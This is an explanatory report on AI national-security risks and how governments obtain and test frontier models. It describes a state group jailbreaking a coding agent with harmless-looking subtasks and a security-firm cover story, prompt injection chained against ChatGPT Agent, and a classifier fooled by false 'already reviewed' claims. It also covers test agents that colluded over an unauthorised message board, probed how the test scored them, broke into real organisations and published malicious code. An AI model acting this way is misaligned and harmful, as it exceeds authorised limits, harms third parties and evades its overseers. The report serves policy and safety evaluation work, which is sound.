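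The difference AI makes is less clear. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a commentary from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that the NCSC had seen attackers use AI, but that none of this use had enabled a new class of attack. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in four familiar ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. Even state-backed intruders often got in through flaws that already had a fix. So far, AI has changed how many attacks succeed more than how bad each one is, and the change is greatest for organisations that install fixes late.

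Security agencies also care a great deal about speed. In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC said that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so it expected a divide between systems that kept pace and a large number that did not. Attackers can take advantage of that divide without building their own models from scratch. The NCSC found that Russian hackers have retrained open-source models to suit their intelligence needs, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

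*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the clearest public case of a state using a frontier model in a cyberattack. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

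The operators chose the targets and built a framework that let the model work with little supervision. To get past the safeguards, they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was working for a security firm on a defensive test. The model then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, collected passwords, and copied and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or reporting public information as secret.

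Anthropic is the main source for this account, and its report lacked the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that other defenders would need to check it. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, so the disclosure advertised its product, but it embarrassed Anthropic just as much because the attackers had fooled its safeguards with a cover story. The campaign matters for the ranking of risks because the model supplied the labour that let a few people attack 30 organisations at once, although a capable state could have broken into any one of them without AI.

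The British government's 2023 forecasts were reasonably accurate. It thought generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, which was only just right, because humans still made some decisions in the Chinese campaign. It expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and the NCSC still finds this three years later. It also thought open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025, and they did not.

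In autumn 2026 the NCSC replaced its 2025 assessment with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers the period to 2028. The agency's tone has also sharpened. In its annual review, it thought AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, according to the summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). About a month later, it published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

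Cyberattack comes first in the public record partly because it is frequent and measurable, and partly because a cyber agency publishes more about its subject than a nuclear or biodefence agency does. The NCSC studies only cyber threats, so it compares them only with each other. The public record therefore cannot show that cyberattack is worse than, say, a biological weapon.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

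An attack with chemical, biological or radiological weapons could do enormous harm, but nobody has publicly shown that a model has helped anyone carry one out. In 2023 the British government thought that generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about these weapons. It also said that a model doesn't supply components, manufacturing equipment or *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn at a laboratory bench and seldom write down. It added that these barriers had been falling and that AI could make them fall faster.

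American advisers have since gone further. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior officials, made AI its sixteenth technology priority after a meeting on AI and biological threats on 4 June 2026. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the commission states that language models "can now provide meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". It is also concerned about biological design tools, which can propose new proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. The commission has urged more spending on biodefence since 2015, so it had an interest in finding the threat serious. Several of the measures it recommends would also be useful against a natural epidemic, so the case for them depends less on how much AI has changed the threat. These measures include disease surveillance,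 faster development of medical countermeasures, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The US centre names biology and chemistry together, but they pose different problems. A chemical agent harms the people exposed to it, while a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first infected. In the formula, the worst biological cases therefore have much higher severity. Chemistry still matters because a small group can use it to do serious harm without keeping an organism alive or starting an epidemic. Of the two, the Super Intelligence Force named only biosecurity in its three areas, though "dual-use applications" is broad enough to include chemistry.

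None of the four lists names nuclear weapons. Generative AI probably adds little to the likelihood of a nuclear attack, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and no model can provide either. A radiological device, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, needs neither, which may be why the British analysts mentioned radiological weapons but not nuclear ones. Yet nuclear knowledge is the clearest example of a risk that gets attention because governments have the experts to judge it. So much of it is classified that government nuclear specialists help to judge models' answers.

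### Terrorism and influence operations

Most of the lists sort risks by what a model can do rather than by an attacker's purpose, so the American lists have no separate heading for terrorism, and terrorists appear mostly as possible users of a biological or chemical weapon. The British analysts did discuss terrorists as a group. They thought generative AI could help with propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and planning an attack, but that dependence on physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks until 2025.

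Governments have been less consistent about influence operations. In 2023 the British government listed six types of risk, and two of them concerned such operations. It warned of realistic bots, faked media and personalised disinformation, and noted that generative AI tools had already proved able to persuade people on political issues. Two years later the NCSC said its assessment did not cover influence operations, and none of the three American lists includes them.

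The reasons on record are about remit and politics. These documents contain no evidence that officials had found the danger smaller than they feared. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the US centre's new mandate in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted by Investing News Network. The British institute had ruled out work on freedom of speech four months earlier. An agency that tests whether a model can sway voters soon has to decide which political messages count as harmful, and neither government wanted its testers to do that.

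A fair argument supports the retreat. The added probability is unusually hard to measure, because people have always tried to influence elections and nobody can rerun an election without the bots. A security agency that polices opinion would also be a danger itself. But an independent researcher could raise the same measurement problem about biological weapons, which stayed on the list.

### Foreign models and stolen ones

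The US centre's interest in foreign models dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an assistant app that alarmed Washington. Trump called it a "wake-up call". Lawmakers moved to ban it from government devices, and the Navy advised its personnel not to use it "in any capacity", according to Investing News Network. The app's technical quality, combined with uncertainty about its security, worried officials. They listed the risk as a precaution, without waiting for a backdoor to be discovered, and asked the centre to find out whether the risk was real.

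Waiting for proof is a poor policy for an organisation that sends confidential data to an app, because the data can't be recalled. The case for precaution is weaker when somebody runs an open-weight model on a computer with no outside connection. The model could still write code with a hidden flaw, but it could not send the user's files anywhere by itself.

Theft of a model's parameters is a separate problem that testing the model will not solve. A perfect evaluation can show how harmful a stolen copy would be, but the probability of theft depends on the company's locks, passwords, staff and networks. Theft also raises every other risk on the list, because a thief can remove the safeguards. The British assessment of 2023 mentioned attacks that extract training data from a model, but not theft of the model itself. The Super Intelligence Force plans a protocol for developers to warn the government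 of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", as quoted by NDTV. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.) Officials would learn of a theft from such a warning, but it could not get the parameters back.

### Agents that act outside their instructions

The risks described so far all involve a person who means harm. In the summer of 2026, governments also had to deal with break-ins that no person had ordered.

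Between 11 and 13 July, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the attack had probably been carried out by its own agents, which it had been running in a test of their hacking skills (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an independent research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published its investigation on 26 August (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's best explanation was that the agents were trying to learn how the test scored them, more than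 to steal the answers.

Anthropic made a similar admission on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. In another case that year, a laboratory's agent entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

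The damage was small compared with that from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. The agents were carrying out a task, not pursuing ambitions of their own, and they got out because the test environment was badly closed and they had enough skill. These cases still change the ranking of risks. Such an event could not happen without the model, so all of the harm counts as added risk. An agency also can't estimate the probability of such an event by asking who would want to cause it.

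The cases also cast doubt on the NCSC's May 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. No person directed the agents at Hugging Face. A possible counterargument is that OpenAI had supplied the agents, the computing power and the instruction to hack something, which an ordinary criminal could not have done. "Unlikely" also means 25–35% on the British scale, and events with those odds happen often. The judgement seems to underestimate the technology, but one such event does not refute it.

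Officials responded within weeks. On 29 September, six American companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to work to ensure their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In October, model control became one of the Super Intelligence Force's three areas. The British government announced £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will watch for uncontrolled AI agents and respond to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The same package gave £60 million to a national automated cyber defence system and £70 million to a centre for finding vulnerabilities, so most of the money still goes to defending against ordinary hacking.

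Trump had dismissed the concerns and blamed "negative forces" for raising them. His own task force took the subject up anyway, which suggests how much the incidents had changed opinion among the people around him. The task force has not yet decided what to do. Under its reported charter, it is to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches, but members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. Such a requirement would also have done little in July, because OpenAI could not have reported the attack until it knew its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

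### What the lists leave out

The British assessment of 2023 defined a *risk* as any exposure to harm, and a *threat* as a risk that involves somebody with malicious intent. It listed risks, so it included biased and discriminatory systems, data leaks, and officials who make worse decisions because they rely on a model's errors. The later lists mostly deal with threats, which by that definition exclude a government's own mistakes, because the officials who make them mean no harm. Nothing in the formula justifies excluding these mistakes. A model that wrongly flags one traveller in a thousand as a suspect causes a frequent small harm, much like the break-ins in the example.

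Surveillance is missing for a related reason. An agency listing dangers to the state is unlikely to include its own powers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects to this. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) compares the memorandum on AI in national security that Trump signed in June 2026 with the one it replaced. President Biden's version came with a framework that banned some uses, marked others as high-impact and in need of extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum has no such framework. EPIC also points out that the new memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the constitution also protects non-citizens in the United States.

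EPIC campaigns for stricter oversight, and its claim that most of the memorandum works against civil liberties is an opinion. Its complaint about the missing framework is more concrete. Without a list of banned or high-impact uses, an official who buys a system to sort intercepted messages has only general law as a guide, and the people in those messages will probably never learn that a model processed them.

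The administration answers that existing law still applies. The memorandum requires agencies to use AI "consistent with" constitutional rights and privacy law. According to NDTV, the Super Intelligence Force has promised to consult civil liberties advocates. Civil liberties are also among the subjects of the report it must give the president within 120 days. Agencies could also argue that courts and regulators are better placed than a unit of hackers and chemists to look for discrimination, because they have more experience with it. That is a good argument for dividing the work when a bank or an employer uses a model, but it is weaker when an intelligence agency does, because secrecy keeps most courts and regulators from seeing what the model did.

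Some Democrats doubt that any list drawn up this way will protect people. According to Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Their criticism applies to all risks, whether or not they are on the list. A president can quickly change a task force's priorities, as the fate of Biden's framework showed.

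## How governments get access to unreleased models

A government that wants to test a model for these risks before release has to get access to it from the developer. American and British officials ask for access, and companies have usually agreed. The European Commission can demand it, and since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine companies that refuse. China requires companies to put most public chatbots through a security assessment before launch.

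### Signing an agreement

The US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a type of agreement that *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their release, and the two sides would research how to measure and reduce the risks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes one early result, a joint American and British test of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024.

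The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its emphasis. On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the centre had also renegotiated the older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The stated purpose in 2024 had been safe and trustworthy AI, while the 2026 aims included a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American frontier laboratories as participants, a count that leaves out Meta.

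Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had taken the announcement off its website by 11 May, possibly because of a dispute inside the administration over how to deal with the developers. Copies survive on NIST's site and at a press-release service. The public knows the terms of the May agreements mainly from these copies, which are only summaries and can leave out whatever the two sides found hardest to agree on.

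### What the evaluators receive

The most detailed accounts of how access works in practice come from the companies. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The basic form of access is an interface, through which the evaluators send prompts and read the replies, much as a paying customer would. Both companies went well beyond this. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company lists what it handed over:

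- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded
- early versions of its classifiers, the filters that look for attempts to get around the safeguards
- documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses the company already knew about and which requests it prohibited
- the classifiers' scores, as the testers worked

The scores show testers whether they are getting closer to evading the filter, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether it blocked a message. If the score for suspected harm falls from, say, 0.9 to 0.6, the tester knows that the last change to the message helped and can keep going in that direction.

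According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI similar material, including "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. The institute could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, the text a monitoring model writes while working out whether an exchange is dangerous. OpenAI turned off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

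Neither company mentions handing over the model's weights. With the weights, a government could run the model on its own computers, retrain it and examine its internal workings without the company watching. However, a spy or a careless employee could leak the government's copy, and the weights are the developer's most valuable asset. The companies' reluctance is therefore understandable, but it means evaluators have to use the developer's servers and trust its assurance that they are testing the same model customers will get.

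Access can begin well before release. Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI access at various stages of development and was in daily contact with them during critical phases. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting the company about once a week. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how it was built, but attacked the product only after its release. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST has not said how many took place before release.

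The 2024 and 2026 announcements don't set a number of days for testing, although the separate classified cyber test created in June 2026 has a window of up to 30 days. They also don't specify who owns the test results, what the government may publish, or how long it may keep a company's documents. These terms matter to a developer because the same officials also see its competitors' models.

Testing a model can expose government secrets. A question about a warhead or an unpublished software flaw can reveal what the tester already knows, and a company running the model on its own servers could read the question. This is probably one reason the 2026 agreements provide for testing in classified environments, though NIST has not explained where the model would run. In March 2026 the centre also began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential,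 according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

Experts from other agencies can take part, directly or through the TRAINS Taskforce, so a company that signs with the centre may also be showing its model to defence or intelligence staff. The 2024 announcement named UK AISI as a partner in giving feedback to the companies, but the surviving text of the 2026 announcement doesn't mention the UK.

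### What the developer gets back

In return, skilled people attack the company's system for free and report what they find. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way to hijack the agent through hidden instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports over the summer.

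Anthropic learned that its early classifiers let harmful material through if a message falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. After another attack, the company redesigned its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that one attack.

These are real improvements, but the companies chose which ones to publish. Neither company mentions a recommendation it rejected or a release it postponed because of a government finding. The accounts are good evidence that the agreements help developers fix their products, but much weaker evidence that the agreements help a government stop a product it thinks is dangerous.

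### Why companies volunteer

Companies give governments access partly because the testers have expertise that few companies could hire. Anthropic says the government testers have deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers might think. Companies also benefit commercially from telling customers that a government has tested the product. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said testing was essential to "building trust and confidence", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

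Government contracts may be another motive. A week before the May 2026 agreements, the Pentagon said it would use the products of seven AI companies on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. A company that wants such work has reason to cooperate with the government, but no public document makes testing by CAISI a condition of it. This motive does not easily explain why Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, since the Pentagon had left Anthropic out of the seven and was fighting it in court.

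Fear of regulation best fits the timing of the agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that the 2024 memoranda came as California legislators prepared to vote on a broad AI bill. The May 2026 agreements came one day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models. Officials and companies must have started negotiating before either date, so the timing proves little by itself. But OpenAI has publicly argued, in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, for a stronger CAISI to lead federal testing and for a single national set of rules, which would spare it from complying with a different law in each state.

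Volunteering has one more attraction, which is that a volunteer can stop.

### Mythos 5.1 and the limits of goodwill

The British arrangements are also voluntary, since no British law requires a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for years, and Microsoft announced an agreement with it in May 2026.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting UK AISI test it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays this from the *Financial Times* and had not verified it. According to the *Financial Times*, comparable American organisations did get the model, and it was the first time a developer had kept a major model from UK AISI before launch. Three months earlier, Anthropic had counted UK AISI among the testers of Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, according to Quartz (2026).

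Anthropic has not explained its decision. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The company therefore had reason to be careful about sharing the next version abroad.

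The refusal may have had a less political cause. A few weeks before the launch, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes these events but does not claim that they caused the refusal. The pause would not explain why American testers still got the model, unless they were doing different tests.

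The British government could do little in response. The Cabinet Office told the *Financial Times* that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Nobody announced a penalty, because the government had no power to impose one. The institute could still test Fable 5.1, which is built on the same underlying model and which Anthropic released on the same day. But like anyone else, it could test that version only with the model's safeguards on and only after the launch, too late for any changes to the safeguards before release.

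### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which include frontier language models. Providers of the most advanced ones must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.

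The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how a model evaluation would work. The Commission issues a decision that states what access it wants and by when. It may ask for an interface, source code, weights, the computers that host the model, or the same access the provider's employees have. It may also order the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. The published American and British terms do not go as far.

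The regulation also covers the matters that the US announcements do not address. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security. The Commission must consider whether an expert had contracts with the model's provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects against conflicts of interest, but it may also exclude some of the people who know these models best, because developers are among the main employers of independent testers.

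The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th. One set of questions concerned models' safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

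According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because, for some AI systems under the Office's supervision, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it sends a false answer. Mondaq describes requests about general-purpose models as legally binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring them or obstructing an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

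The threat of a fine seems necessary to get companies to share information. In March 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers applied, an EU official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share even the training-data summary that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). But fining an American company carries political risk. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

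### China's assessment before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. During an inspection, the provider must also explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works.

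A February 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and reviewers check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. Other categories include discrimination and commercial violations.

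This gives Chinese officials a legal say over every new chatbot before launch, which no Western government has. However, the assessment covers what a service tells the public with its filters on. A model could pass easily and still be very good at writing exploits for someone who had removed the filters. China's filing system therefore covers many services but reveals little about the cyber and weapons risks that Western testers put first. Chinese security agencies may run deeper tests in secret, but the filing rules are not evidence of that.

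### Asking and ordering compared

| | United States (company agreements) | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Access before release, sometimes during development | Access before release, sometimes during development | Deadline set in each decision; mainly for models on the market | Assessment before a public service opens |
| Depth | Models without safeguards, internal documents | Models without safeguards, internal documents, monitors' reasoning | First requests sought information; weights and source code possible | Filing, test answers, explanations of data and algorithms |
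| Legal force | 2024 memoranda not binding; 2026 testing voluntary | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |
| If a company refuses | Government loses early access | Government loses early access | Fine, or limits on the model's availability in the EU | The service cannot lawfully open to the public |

The EU has the deepest formal access of the four, but the voluntary agreements have produced the best public evidence of deep testing, and they did so before the EU could enforce anything. This is partly because useful access takes work by the developer. OpenAI, for example, built special configurations for UK AISI and changed them as the results came in. The Commission can order a company to hand over its source code, but it would struggle to make the company's engineers respond quickly and find creative ways to help testers.

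The argument for compulsory access is that companies have the strongest reason to refuse when they are racing a competitor or suspect their model will do badly, which is also when a government most needs access. Meta, for example, wasn't among the companies in the May 2026 US announcement and has declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but it still has to obey the AI Act if it offers such a model in Europe.

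The two approaches can also work together, because a company may cooperate more readily if it knows that the government could compel it. The Commission's preference for dialogue before a formal request relies on this. The US government has less leverage. Its testing centre had no permanent basis in law in May 2026, so a future commerce secretary could close it, leaving nobody to carry out the agreements.

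### Models that never leave the laboratory

None of these routes gives a government a reliable view of the models that a company uses only internally. The 2024 American agreements covered "major new models", but a company knows it has such a model before the government does. CAISI has seen only the unreleased models that developers chose to show it.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Providers must notify the European Commission of models that pose a systemic risk within two weeks of meeting the criteria or learning that they will. This notice could arrive before release, but it doesn't give the Commission access to the model. China's Interim Measures also exempt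 research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public.

The exemptions have a good purpose, since a developer can't file papers for every failed experiment. But they rest on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous mainly when customers get it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside OpenAI's own tests. A company could also use a powerful internal model for months to write software or help build its successor. During that time a spy could steal the model, and the government might not know that it existed.

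A model can change after officials test it. The developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter before the launch. An evaluator who has the weights could detect any change to the parameters by comparing the tested copy with the final one, but an evaluator who has only an interface would have to run the tests again.

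## How a national-security evaluation is carried out

Once officials have access to a model, they have to turn a worry such as "this could help someone break into a power company" into a task they can score. Evaluators first describe the attacker they have in mind and choose a task that stands in for the attacker's problem. They then get the best performance they can out of the model, score it, and compare the score with a person's or an earlier model's. Finally, they judge what the result means for security and write it up.

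In draft guidance on automated tests from January 2026, the US centre advised evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how the results will be used, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). The centre also warned that automated tests work best on structured tasks with checkable answers, and less well on tasks that are subjective or involve people. Governments therefore use several kinds of test, which differ considerably in cost, speed and what they can prove.

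### Describing the attacker

A *threat model* describes who might do harm, how, and what stops them now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the attacker, the tools the attacker already has and the bottleneck that the AI model would remove. It then asks them to work out how removing that bottleneck would change the attack's speed, scale, reliability or secrecy, or the expertise it requires.

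Which task is worth testing depends on the bottleneck, the step that holds an attacker back. Suppose a criminal has a stolen password for one office computer and wants the company's customer database, but doesn't know how to get from one machine to the next. The evaluator needs a task in which the model has to cross the network. A quiz on networking terms would be a poor test, since the criminal could look those up. For a would-be poisoner or bioterrorist, the bottleneck might be finding a method or carrying it out in a laboratory. A set of questions can test whether a model helps with finding a method, but only a trial with people comes close to testing whether it helps with the laboratory work.

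### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known cyber test, "The Last Ones", is a *cyber range*, a network of simulated computers with deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. To do this, it must survey the machines, exploit flaws, steal passwords and take programs apart to see how they work. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

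A language model only produces text, so evaluators run it inside an agent program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of how computing power changes test results, describes an agent that follows a pattern known as ReAct, in which the model writes what it intends to do, issues a command, reads the output and decides again. The agent uses Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools installed, and some additional cyber tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels. No model can process that much text at once, so the software condenses older parts of the record as the run goes on.

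Scoring is the easy part because a program can check whether the model has reached a given point. The steps form nine milestones, so a run that stalls partway gets partial credit.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged only about 18, not far ahead of Opus 4.6. Perhaps the middle of the attack contains one or two hard obstacles, and a run that gets past them tends to reach the end.

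The institute also gives models shorter "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which they must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos solved 73% of them. Success at single tasks doesn't guarantee success at a chain of them. A model that had one try at each of 32 steps, with a 73% chance each time, would finish about once in 24,000 runs. It would need a 96% chance at each step to finish three runs in ten, and 98% to finish six in ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can usually try again, but they show how a small gain in reliability can double the number of completed attacks.

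### What ten attempts can prove

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Luck could account for much of the apparent doubling in a month, because ten attempts are few.

A standard way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the interval runs between the two values of

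[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96. A method that produces such intervals will capture the true success rate about 95% of the time. For 3 successes in 10, the middle of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192)/1.384, or about 0.36, and it extends 0.25 either way.

| Model and range | Attempts finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
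| Mythos Preview, newer version, May, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, first report, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, later report, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the two Mythos versions overlap from 31% to 60%. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it's worth testing the difference directly. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts were bound to succeed, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time, far too often for such a gap to prove progress. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that is over eight billion tokens in total.

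The institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos could not complete it and got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. This second result strengthens the case for progress, although the samples from both ranges are still small.

News reports tend to leave out the uncertainty. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's 2 completions of the range with Mythos's 3. It took these results, along with GPT-5.5's better results on some shorter tasks, as a sign that defenders were losing their head start. That may well have been true, but the two models differed by only one completion on the range, and UK AISI's next report gave GPT-5.5 three completions as well.

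For some security purposes, the exact success rate hardly matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the first failure.

### Nobody is defending the network

The test range has no active defenders to notice an attack, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. A real company might disconnect the infected machine after the first clumsy scan. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

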